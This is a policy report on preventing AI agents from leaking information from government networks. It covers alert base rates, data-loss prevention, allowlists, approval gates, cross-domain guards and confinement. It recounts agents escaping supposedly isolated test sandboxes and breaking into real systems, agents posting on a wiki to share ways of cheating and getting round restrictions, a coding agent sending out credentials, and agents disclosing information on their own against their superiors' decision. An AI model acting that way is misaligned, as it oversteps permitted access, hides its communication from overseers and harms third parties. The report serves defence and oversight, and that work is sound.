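The false-positive rate has to be close to one in a million for an alert to have even odds of being real. Those odds also depend on the assumed number of real attempts. If there were 500 a day instead of five, the original detector would produce 475 true alerts and 5,000 false ones, so about 9% of alerts would be real. An agency that discovered this many attempts would probably withdraw the model instead of hiring more analysts.

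False alarms were a problem in intrusion detection before AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produced a million audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with a detector that caught every intrusion record, only two-thirds of alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of one in 1,000. He expected the situation to get worse as faster computers produced more records without a matching rise in intrusions. Agents fit that prediction because they add a large amount of mostly innocent activity.

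Axelsson found no experiments on how computer security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false. If security analysts react the same way, even a false-positive rate of one in a million would be too high in the example above.

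The arithmetic is slightly too pessimistic because it counts each false alert as separate work. Many copies of an agent may trigger alerts for the same reason, and an analyst could then dismiss them together. However, this risks dismissing a real attempt in the same group.

### Narrow rules about recipients

A narrow rule may work better than a general search for unusual behavior, because innocent sessions often look unusual in some way but very few involve an email to a newspaper. The agency could write a trigger that fires when an agent working on readiness data tries to message a news organization, a foreign government or another recipient it has no reason to contact.

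Suppose, again only as an illustration, that such a rule catches 60% of the five daily attempts and wrongly flags one innocent session in a million. It would produce three real alerts and five false ones a day. The general detector would catch more attempts, but an analyst would have to go through about 5,000 alerts to find them. The narrow rule's alerts are also quicker to check, because the analyst can see the recipient and does not have to work out why a score was high.

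Axelsson drew much the same distinction between anomaly detection and what he called signature detection, which looks for conduct defined in advance. Signature detection suits violations that an agency can easily write into a policy, but it is poor at finding anything new. A rule about recipients would miss an outside party that nobody had thought to list. It would also have missed the disclosure in the Atlas scenario, because a human colleague made it.

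The rule also has to depend on the agent's job. An agent in a public affairs office may write to reporters every day, and a message to an inspector general may be an official report. An agency whose agents have narrow jobs could reverse the rule and list the recipients each agent is allowed to contact, which is usually a much shorter list.

General anomaly scores would still be useful. Analysts could review the highest scores each day, or use them to decide which of the narrow rule's alerts to open first. After a confirmed incident, they could also search old sessions for similar conduct, because the question is then specific and a real match is much more likely.

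### Detecting a message and stopping it

The task force's guide calls for UAM to present activity to analysts "ideally in near real-time". This describes how fast the data should arrive, but an analyst may take much longer to open the alert. Agencies do not publish how long analysts take, but even a short delay could be too long when the user is an agent.

Suppose the readiness agent sends its email at 2:00 p.m. and the monitoring software raises an alert five seconds later. An analyst who opens the alert at 2:20 has responded quickly by most standards, but by then the reporter has had the assessment for 20 minutes. The Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

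Some actions are impossible to undo even if someone notices them at once. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an August incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. A disclosure to a newspaper or a foreign service is at least as hard to undo.

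To prevent a disclosure, the system has to stop the tool call before it runs. Pistillo and colleagues recommend monitoring that reports an AI model's harmful actions and promptly blocks them. The Five Eyes agencies suggest human approval for outgoing data, as well as pausing an agent when its behavior is abnormal and automatically reducing its permissions. They also advise that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

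A false positive that blocks an agent interrupts somebody's work instead of just taking up an analyst's time. In the example with 5 million sessions, a detector that paused every flagged session would wrongly interrupt about 5,000 a day. But the officer who started the agent could often resolve the pause in a few seconds by checking the recipient and the message. That burden might be acceptable when spread across thousands of users, whereas the same 5,000 alerts would overwhelm a central team. However, people who see many harmless requests may start approving them without reading them. Asking for approval only when a message would leave the organization would reduce the number of requests.

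User approval is also a weak safeguard if the user wants the disclosure. For the most sensitive material, the agency could require a second person, as the NSA did for transfers to removable media after Snowden's leaks.

An alert may still come early enough if an agent's actions trigger it before the agent sends anything. In the Atlas scenario, the agent's superiors had rejected its concern before it tried to email the auditors. An alert triggered by that rejection could have prompted someone to review the agent's access before the attempt.

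Anthropic wants its models to raise concerns internally, and an agency should prefer that to an email to the press. If every internal objection set off such a trigger and led to suspicion or a shutdown, users might instruct their agents not to object, and the agency would lose its earliest warning. It would make more sense to send the concern to an official who can answer it, and to limit the agent's outside access until the official responds.

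## Data-loss prevention and text written by an agent

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software checks the content of outgoing messages and decides within seconds which may leave, so that a disclosure can be stopped before it happens. It is good at recognizing copies of protected documents, but an agent mostly writes new text.

### Where DLP inspects a message

IBM's *What is data loss prevention (DLP)?* distinguishes data in use, in motion and at rest, and organizations place their DLP software accordingly. On an employee's computer, the software can check a file as she copies it to a drive. On a mail server, it checks emails and attachments, and at the network exit, it checks uploads and other web traffic. An agent running on a server sends nothing through the employee's computer, so only the mail-server and network-exit checks would apply to its messages.

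Companies have also recently begun inspecting text on its way to outside AI providers. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that does this at a payments company. An agency could put a similar check in the program that runs an agent, because that program handles every tool call before the call takes effect.

A check in the wrong place can miss even obviously sensitive material. MeriTalk reported a case described by Brandon Dixon of the security company Ent, in which human resources staff at a hospitality company uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI. Their employer had approved WhatsApp but not the AI feature.

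Wherever it sits, the software handles an outgoing item in roughly the same way:

1. It extracts the text from the message and any attachments.
2. It compares the text with its rules and its records of protected documents.
3. It scores the result, often by combining several weak matches.
4. It applies the organization's policy, which may be to allow the item, flag it for later review, hold it for a person or block it.

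The payments company's gateway can also mask a sensitive value or replace it with a realistic substitute. These methods work better for a card number than for a readiness assessment, where the whole conclusion may be sensitive. The company sets a separate policy for each use, partly because false alarms are more acceptable in some uses than in others.

### What each method recognizes

The simplest data-loss prevention method looks for classification markings. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010) requires a Secret document to show its level at the top and bottom of its pages and a symbol such as "(S)" before each paragraph. An email on a classified system must show its overall classification in the first line, so a mail server can also hold any unmarked message.

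But software that reads markings can't check whether they are right. It would flag the regulation itself, which prints sample markings, and it would miss a Secret paragraph that someone forgot to mark. An Air Force notice from August 2026 described high error rates and frequent over-classification by human classifiers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

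Keyword and pattern rules look for project names or for strings with a known format. CyberDefenders' *What is Data Loss Prevention (DLP)?* gives credit card and Social Security numbers as examples. These rules ignore context, but *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* points out that whether a number is sensitive can depend on the words around it. The payments company therefore combines the rules with a trained model that reads the surrounding text.

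Fingerprinting compares outgoing text with documents the organization has registered. The software computes short codes from each protected document and looks for the same codes in outgoing items. A match is strong evidence of copying, but false alarms can occur when a protected report quotes something public, such as a law. The method also can't recognize unregistered documents.

Trained classifiers learn from examples what sensitive text tends to look like, so they can flag a document they have never processed. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, measured how well this works on real government text. They labeled 16,000 documents from the State Department cables that Manning leaked as sensitive or not, according to each document's official classification, and removed the leftover markings.

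A simple word-counting classifier scored 99% on the raw cables and 86% on the cleaned set. Much of its performance on the raw cables probably came from detecting the markings, though the two sets also differed in other ways that may explain part of the drop. The best model, BERT, a small language model from 2018, was 89% accurate on the cleaned set. It missed about 13% of the sensitive cables, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the others.

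That false-positive rate would be unworkable for ordinary mail. If an office's mail resembled the cables, 100,000 harmless messages a day would produce about 8,000 false alarms. Liu and Kuhn write in *Data Loss Prevention* that a typical enterprise handles millions of emails a day. Zainab and colleagues list a 2011 DLP classifier that missed only about 3% of sensitive documents, but they question such results because the researchers did not describe removing markings.

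Some of a classifier's apparent errors are mistakes by the officials who labeled the documents. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), which tested classifiers on diplomatic cables from the 1970s, found such mistakes among both the false alarms and the misses.

### A marked report and a short allegation

Suppose the readiness agent works on an unclassified network with outside email and finds signs that a unit has reported broken vehicles as ready. It could email a reporter with a maintenance report marked as CUI attached, or it could instead write the reporter three sentences of its own accusing the unit's commander of false reporting.

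| Method | Marked report attached | Allegation in the agent's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Markings | Present on the report | Probably none |
| Keywords and patterns | Many chances to match | Few chances to match |
| Fingerprints | A match, if the agency registered the report | No copied passage to match |
| Trained classifier | Pages of text to judge | Three sentences to judge |

Copied text keeps features of the original that data-loss prevention (DLP) software can match, so several detection methods can confirm each other's results. But an agent can state the same protected fact in new text that has none of the features most DLP software compares.

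Classification rules also apply to classified information that has been reworded. *Derivative classification*, a State Department section of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the term to include "paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified. If the three sentences restated a Secret fact, they would be Secret too.

Saved prompts and tool results give an agency one advantage, because they show what the agent has read. The software could then give everything the agent writes the highest marking found on anything the agent has read. This would catch many restatements, but one sensitive file would also put a restrictive label on every harmless sentence that followed. Under federal rules, classifiers are to avoid that where practicable by preparing versions that more people can read.

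### Conclusions that no source contains

Carrying markings forward from sources also fails when the sensitive fact appears in none of them. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) lets an agency classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that meets the normal standard for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal.

Officials have sometimes classified lists of unclassified project titles because the lists revealed trends in secret research, according to a handbook chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The main argument against this practice, which the chapter also gives, is that classifying a compilation achieves little if an adversary can collect and compile the same items independently. That argument is weaker for an agent on a government network, since much of what it reads is not public.

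A fingerprint check would have no original to compare with the readiness assessment in Garrett Lee's example. Each source could also be correctly marked at a lower level than the assessment. Even in a properly marked compilation, every paragraph may carry a "(U)" for unclassified while the document as a whole is Secret. Someone has to decide that the combined information is Secret before software can enforce that classification.

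### Who marks an agent's text

Federal rules assign the marking of text drawn from classified sources to people. Obama's order requires "persons" who apply these markings to identify themselves and take training every two years. In a notice on that training, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2011), which sets the government's classification standards, defined these classifiers as "individuals" who extract, summarize or otherwise reuse classified information. An agent can summarize classified information, but it is not an individual and cannot take the training.

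The natural solution is for the officer who asked for the text to mark its classification, but this works only if she reads it before the agent sends it. Otherwise, the text leaves before anyone has decided how to classify it.

The procedure for classifying a new conclusion depends on a person noticing that the text might be sensitive. If existing classification guidance covers the combination of facts, the officer can apply that guidance. If the combination reveals something the guidance does not cover, the Code of Federal Regulations requires her to refer it to an official with the authority to classify new information. She must protect the material until the responsible agency decides, which it has 30 days to do.

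The rule for database queries probably comes closest to covering an agent's answers. When a system can't determine the right marking for a query result, it must show the highest classification of anything in the database, with a warning not to use the result as a source for marking other documents. On a Secret network, this default would over-mark many answers but keep them protected. But on an unclassified network, the highest level in the database is unclassified, so the default would mark as unclassified a compilation that ought to be Secret.

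Guidance on AI has focused on what people enter into AI systems. In a March 2026 notice, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering classified information or CUI into AI systems with internet access or other connections to unapproved environments. The notice does not assign anyone to mark what an AI system produces. None of the later notices ISOO (2026) had listed by early November was about AI.

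The Defense Department may eventually be able to make classification decisions faster. In an October 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small pilot of AI-aided classification tools within 180 days. If it succeeds, the system will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. DLP software might then be able to check an agent's text against current decisions before it is sent. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce human labeling errors but could also misclassify information faster. He also raised the compilation problem, in which an adversary could piece together something sensitive from separately declassified facts.

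### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review a message for meaning, even when the message has no marking or copied passage. It could recognize the three sentences about the commander as an accusation of false reporting and compare them with everything the agent had read. This kind of review closes much of the gap between how well DLP detects copied text and how well it detects new text.

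Automated classification has also become more practical recently. In 2024, a specialist quoted in Federal News Network's *Navy explores generative AI to automate security classification* said that generative AI had changed "really not much" and that automated classification was "still really hard." Models have since become much better at judging text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models whether a human or an AI had supplied a document's prose and its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right 27% of the time, GPT-5.2, from 2025, did so 59% of the time, and current frontier models reach 91%. These figures are evidence of general progress, but they don't measure accuracy on classified text, because recognizing an author is a different task from recognizing a secret.

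*You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) is closer to DLP. It tested how well models could find sensitive material, such as credentials and personal information, that researchers had left in their papers' source files. GPT-5 found all 50 credentials in the test set, with 3 false alarms, and 42 of 44 items of personal information, with 16 false alarms. Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight model that an organization can run on its own computers, found every item in both categories, with 2 false alarms for credentials and 11 for personal information. The paper put the cost of checking 100,000 articles at $840 with GPT-5 and $47 with Qwen.

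At those prices, reviewing a million items as long as a research paper would cost $8,400 or $470, and most emails are much shorter. Cost is therefore a weak objection to reviewing outgoing messages, although it would rise if the reviewer also had to read classification guides and the agent's source files.

Where the reviewer runs may matter more. According to *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026), governments typically want to process sensitive documents on their own infrastructure, which limits their use of the larger commercial models. Open-weight models did well at finding credentials, but the best reached only 63% on the authorship task. The US military may be less constrained than other agencies, since its May agreements are meant to bring commercial frontier models onto classified networks.

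A reviewer can understand a sentence and still not know whether it is classified. A remark that a unit's trucks are waiting for parts might be routine in March but sensitive in June, just before a deployment. Classification guides are meant to settle such questions, and federal rules require them to state precisely which elements need protection and at what level. But the Air Force notice also listed outdated documentation as a problem, and a model that followed an outdated guide would repeat the guide's errors.

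False alarms would remain a burden, as they are in activity monitoring. Agencies could reduce the work by running the quick checks for markings and copies first, then using a model on what remains, and asking a person to review only the doubtful cases. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes even its combined system as a way to reduce exposure, not a guarantee.

### Messages with nothing to protect

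The false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police contained no protected information, so DLP software would have been correct to let it through.

The same could be true of an accurate allegation. An agent might tell a regulator that a manager had ignored safety complaints without including any classified information. Obama's order forbids agencies from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, so the misconduct may be unclassified even when the program around it is secret. The agent would still be reporting unilaterally if it sent the message without permission.

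DLP can also flag authorized messages. If an employee sends a classified report to an inspector general through an approved channel, the report's markings and fingerprints would match even though the disclosure is authorized. The content of a message does not show whether the agent had permission to contact the recipient, so an agency needs separate rules about whom its agents may write to.

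## Limits on outbound communication where an outside connection exists

Rules about whom an agent may contact matter most on networks with a route to the internet, such as NIPRNet and many of the environments where companies test their models. Software outside the model enforces the strongest rules, so a message to an unapproved recipient fails whatever the model's reason for sending it. In several incidents in 2026, the limits were much weaker and consisted of an instruction in a prompt or a barrier that people believed was in place.

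### Tools, destinations and recipients

The simplest limit is to give the agent no tool that can send anything. If the readiness agent can search databases and write an answer but has no email, web or code tool, its only reader is the officer who asked the question. It can't write to a newspaper, a regulator or a foreign official by itself, although a person could still pass its text on, as the junior researcher did in the Atlas scenario. The drawback is that people have to do all the sending. The agent could draft a query to a parts supplier, but it couldn't send it or follow up on a late reply.

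An agent without an email tool can still send information out if it can run code that reaches outside services. That access is hard to block for programming agents, which often need to download software libraries and read documentation. An agency can keep approved copies of both inside its network, but staff then have to review and update them, and programmers have to wait for anything new.

If an agent does need to send messages, an allowlist can restrict where they go. A network gateway can list permitted destinations, and a mail server can list permitted recipients. Suppose the readiness agent may email only 12 addresses in a logistics office. The server would block a message to a reporter because the address is not one of the 12, even if the agency had never heard of the reporter.

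An allowlist that permitted connections only to the practice form would also have kept the Anthropic test model from reaching a real government site. The model produced 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega*. The State Department processed none of them.

Allowlists suit narrow jobs better than open-ended ones. An agent that researches suppliers or foreign news can't know in advance which sites it will need, and whenever a site is missing from the list, the agent must either stop or ask an administrator for access. Administrators with many requests may start approving whole categories of sites, and a list of 10,000 sites protects much less than a list of 12. The list should also set separate permissions for reading and sending, since many sites that are useful to read also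 accept forms, uploads or posts. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, went through a form on an ordinary public page.

### Approval before a message leaves

An agency can also require a person to approve each message. The program that runs the agent holds the message, shows the person the recipient, the full text and any attachments, and sends it only if the person agrees. This can catch a disclosure that an allowlist would let through, such as a sensitive readiness figure in an email to an approved supplier. But the agent can no longer work unattended, because if it finishes a task at 2 a.m., the result has to wait until someone comes in to approve it.

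Approval also takes staff time. If a team's agents sent 400 messages a day and a careful check took 30 seconds, one person would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes a day on checks. If the agency exempted messages to recipients on the allowlist, and only 5% went to anyone else, that person would have 20 messages to check, which would take about ten minutes. But nobody would then read the exempt messages, so data-loss prevention software would have to catch any sensitive content in them.

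Approvers can judge an email more easily than they can judge a computer program. When a coding agent asks to run a script, the user may not be able to tell what data the script will send or where. The user's approval then adds little protection, and a destination allowlist is probably the better safeguard.

### Separate credentials and rate limits

Separate credentials limit the data an agent can send. If the readiness agent logs in as the officer, it can open everything she can. If it has its own account, an administrator can restrict it to the maintenance database for the length of the task and can cancel the account after an incident without locking her out. The account doesn't block any messages by itself. It also slows new work, because someone has to grant permission for each data source, and an agent may stop halfway through a task when it reaches a folder nobody gave it permission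 to open.

A rate limit caps how many messages or how much data an agent can send in a given time. It can stop an agent from sending out a whole database or flooding a website, and it gives analysts more time to respond to an alert. It does almost nothing to stop a single email to a reporter. An agency that caps each of its 1,000 agents at ten messages a day still allows 10,000 messages a day, so it also needs a cap on the total. Legitimate work that comes in bursts, such as notifying every unit about a faulty part, would need an exemption.

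### The Claude Code agent on NIPRNet

On October 29, 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor at the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Defense Department system. WIRED relied on unnamed sources and said only that the incident happened earlier in the year. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) describes the system as a centralized environment that several intelligence agencies use. The system runs on NIPRNet and holds CUI.

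The contractor reportedly gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and start cloud servers. These credentials gave it administrative access without the security controls of the normal login process. The agent also needed an internet connection for its work. It ran for about two months before anyone identified it and fixed the weakness.

WIRED's sources said the agent appeared to have sent the contractor's credentials, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website, which WIRED did not name. IBTimes UK reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had previously flagged the site as high-risk because of a flaw that could let attackers steal credentials, but there is no public evidence that anyone exploited it. The agent ran for two months, and the published accounts don't establish when it sent the data or whether it did so more than once. TechRadar's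 *It's 100 percent a national security threat* describes the credential leak as confirmed, which is stronger than the wording in the other two accounts.

Accenture told WIRED that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not identify the investigators or say whether it disputed that the agent was connected and sent data. The department declined to comment on its networks. The public record therefore consists of a detailed account from unnamed sources and a general denial.

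The sources also said that Accenture had not initially told the government. Contractors must report qualifying cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, but IBTimes UK noted that nobody has publicly established whether that rule applied. Matt Triner, founder of the consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that an incident like the one described would have to be reported, but that contractors can fear losing business if they disclose a breach.

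A map of the network could help an attacker find its most important systems. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned that developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to classified networks, where code that behaved normally on NIPRNet could do harm. WIRED found no indication that intruders had reached a classified system.

If the sources are right, the agent sent sensitive data out during a programming job. None of them describes this as an attempt at whistleblowing. Requiring human approval would have meant relying on the contractor who had made the connection, and an agency can't issue separate credentials to an agent it doesn't know about. The department currently bars its staff from using Claude, but a ban does not detect a hidden connection. A destination allowlist at the network's exit would probably have worked best, because it applies to all traffic,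 including traffic from an unapproved agent.

### Test environments that were supposed to be isolated

NIPRNet's connection to the internet was known. In two sets of incidents disclosed in July 2026, AI companies discovered that their models had reached the internet during tests meant to keep them offline.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of hacking ability, with reduced refusals and without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. The test environment restricted network access, but the models reached the open internet and took a limited amount of private data while looking for answers to the test.

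Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and the company disclosed it on July 16, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. An OpenAI security alert followed on July 19, and investigators made the connection the next day. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had already seen agents using forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know the full significance of the agents' activity. OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected service on July 8, and the agents regained internet access the same day.

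OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs (about one in 23,500), in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

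In the incident Anthropic initially judged most serious, Claude obtained a company's credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was online. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

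The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had identified all three by the next day. It notified the organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic revised this account. Its first search had missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had written that it took the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic later concluded that the models had favored this interpretation despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

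Experiments support the revised explanation. Researchers reran the most worrying case, which involved the harmful software, and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

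An agency should be careful about telling an agent that its network is isolated. If the network has an outside connection, the agent may treat real people and systems as part of an exercise.

### The wiki incident

Another group of OpenAI agents had permission to use the web. Starting in May 2026, they made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, and turned it into a message board. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on September 4 that the agents used it to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions.

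In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reported that the researchers who discovered the activity thought OpenAI had probably allowed the agents to read websites but not post on them. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents in the Hugging Face breach were a separate group and had no permission to be online at all.

A moderator of the wiki was already deleting the agents' pages in June, and the outside researchers found them in late August. Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks when the story came out. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) reports that the researchers suspect the company found out in June, when the site had visitors from internet addresses associated with OpenAI. Posts fell sharply after that month.

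OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the Reuters story. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the incident similar to misalignment examples it had already published. It also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior and that OpenAI was working on a framework. This reasoning is understandable for research findings, but it does not account for the people who ran the website. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up, and Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not been in touch.

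Investigators later found traces on more than ten other sites. One counted 18 and another group counted 23, though Reuters could not verify every claim. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation reported on October 5 that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated, along with heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

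The agents on DseWiki were writing to one another, not to the press or a regulator, but anyone could read the wiki. If agents working with CUI had put some of it in their notes, they would have made an unauthorized disclosure, even though they meant the notes only for other agents. An allowlist that did not include the wiki would have blocked this disclosure, but a trigger for messages to journalists would have missed it. A cap on the agents' total posts could also have interrupted the activity long before it reached 15,000 edits.

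### Testing a stated limit

Anthropic listed two precautions that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely: checking every path to the internet before the tests began, and monitoring the logs as the tests ran. An agency could do much the same before it gives an agent real data:

1. Testers list the destinations and recipients that the agent should not be able to reach.
2. They try harmless connections and messages to a sample of these from inside the agent's own environment.
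3. They confirm that each attempt fails and that it appears in a log the agent cannot alter.
4. They repeat the test after any change to the network, the agent's tools or the model.

Repeating the test matters because repairs can fail, as OpenAI's did within a day. Such a test can reveal a broken limit, but it can't prove that a limit will always hold, because testers try only the routes they think of. OpenAI had designed its environment to be isolated, but its models found a way out that the company had not anticipated. Outbound connections would still need ongoing monitoring.

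Someone also has to be responsible for testing the limits. Anthropic and Irregular both helped run the evaluations, and neither knew that the connection was open. A government deployment may involve a model developer, a cloud provider, a contractor that builds the agent and the agency that owns the network, so there are more chances for the same misunderstanding. A contract could name the party responsible for testing and set a deadline for telling the agency about any failure. Two of the organizations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing, so the agency can't rely on the recipient of a message to report it.

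### What the cyber tests can predict about classified deployments

These incidents don't provide a usable estimate of how often an agent on a classified network would contact an outsider. In the hacking tests, the developers had instructed their models to break into a system and retrieve hidden information. Some tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An agent summarizing maintenance reports would have much less reason to look for a way out of its network.

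When Anthropic's follow-up tests simulated its most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, so these rates do not predict how the models would behave in office work. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

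The developers had also removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later found that Claude Fable 5's cyberattack filters would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth, and that the filters on autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of them. But an agency shouldn't assume that these safeguards would also stop a leak. Filters designed to detect hacking might not block an ordinary email to a newspaper with a readiness assessment attached.

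Military deployments have also been quite different from these tests. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the Defense Department used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, on top of existing software in tightly controlled settings. Secret and Top Secret networks have no ordinary route to the internet. The incidents are more relevant to coding agents on unclassified networks, where they may run for hours with broad permissions and an outside connection.

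## Air gaps and cross-domain guards

A message that an agent writes on a Secret network should be able to reach a newspaper only if a cross-domain solution passes it to a less classified network or a person takes it out. Separating networks is therefore the strongest technical control against leaks to the press. It protects much less against disclosure to people already on the network, who on some military networks include foreign officers.

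An air gap means no connection exists, so a network with a guard at its edge is not air-gapped. People often call SIPRNet and JWICS air-gapped anyway. The distinction matters for AI agents because an air gap blocks every message, while a guard blocks only those that fail its checks.

### Up freely, down only after review

An official could read a paper document only if their clearance was at least as high as its classification. *Security Policies*, by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, explains that under this rule information may flow upward freely but downward only when an authorized person declassifies it. Some information has to move down, as in one Pentagon system for planning troop movements, where staff develop the overall plans at a high classification and later send parts of them to lower levels as orders. A guard examines each record before releasing it.

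In 1973 D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned this rule into a mathematical model for computers, in response to US Air Force concerns about secrecy on shared mainframes. The Bell-LaPadula model has two main rules:

1. **No read up:** a program may not read data at a higher level than its own.
2. **No write down:** a program may not write data to a lower level than its own.

Suppose the readiness agent runs at the Secret level. The model would give it these permissions:

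| File | Level | May the agent read it? | May the agent write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts catalog | Unclassified | Yes | No |
| Deployment schedule | Secret | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence assessment | Top Secret | No | Yes |

The last permission exists because adding text to a Top Secret file reveals nothing to anyone at a lower level. Real systems often forbid it anyway, for reasons such as preventing tampering.

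An email to a reporter has to reach an unclassified network, so it would break the second rule even if it contained nothing classified. Unlike data-loss prevention, the rule depends only on the security levels of the program and the destination.

Levels are only part of a label. Each label also has a set of categories, such as the name of a restricted project. Label *a* "dominates" label *b* if

level(*a*) ≥ level(*b*) and categories(*a*) ⊇ categories(*b*)

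The symbol ⊇ means that *a* has every category *b* has, and possibly more. A program may read a file if the program's label dominates the file's, and may write to it if the file's label dominates the program's. An agent with a Top Secret label but no cryptography category could not read a Secret file in the cryptography category.

The "no write down" rule came from a fear that a cleared user might unknowingly run a malicious program that copied secrets to a place where its author could collect them. The designers therefore wanted the system to enforce the policy whatever users or their programs did. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) defined the model's "subjects" as running programs, which it treated as surrogates for users. An AI agent fits that definition whether or not it counts as a person, and the model never relied on the subject's loyalty or fear of prison.

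The model relies on correct labels. The computer scientist John McLean described an imaginary System Z, in which any user could ask an administrator to lower a file's classification temporarily. Every read and write followed the two rules, but low-level users could see everything. Later versions of the model added a condition on when labels may change. An agency using AI agents would need a similar restriction, because an agent that could relabel its own output would make the "no write down" rule useless.

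Labels can also rise too easily. Under the "high water mark" principle, an agent's text gets the highest marking of anything the agent has read, which over-marks harmless text. Anderson and colleagues describe workstations built around a related idea, floating labels, as ultimately unsuccessful. The labels either rose too far too fast or rose more slowly and missed some improper flows. An agent that searches several databases for each question would probably have the same problem within minutes.

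Purple Penelope, a British government program, let users lower the label on their work, but they had to confirm the release through an interface that other software could not operate, and the system kept a record. This design would suit AI agents well because an agent could propose a release, but only a person could confirm it.

### The confinement problem

Bell and LaPadula's rules cover the files and messages that a system tracks. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, also published in 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered whether anyone could block every other route for information. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants it to return the answer to the customer and send nothing to anyone else.

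Lampson pointed out that a program that works badly produces wrong answers as evidence, while a program that leaks generally leaves no sign. An officer could likewise get an excellent readiness assessment from an agent and never learn that the agent had also sent it elsewhere.

His first solution was total isolation, in which the confined program uses no other program. He considered this impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can reveal something. A more workable rule was that any program a confined program uses must be either trusted or confined too. For an agent, this applies to every tool and every other agent it calls. Restricting the readiness agent would achieve little if its search tool could send queries to an outside service.

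Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between uses. Many agents would fail this test because they save notes or user preferences. If two officers with access to different projects share such an agent, it could reveal one officer's material to the other without sending anything off the network.

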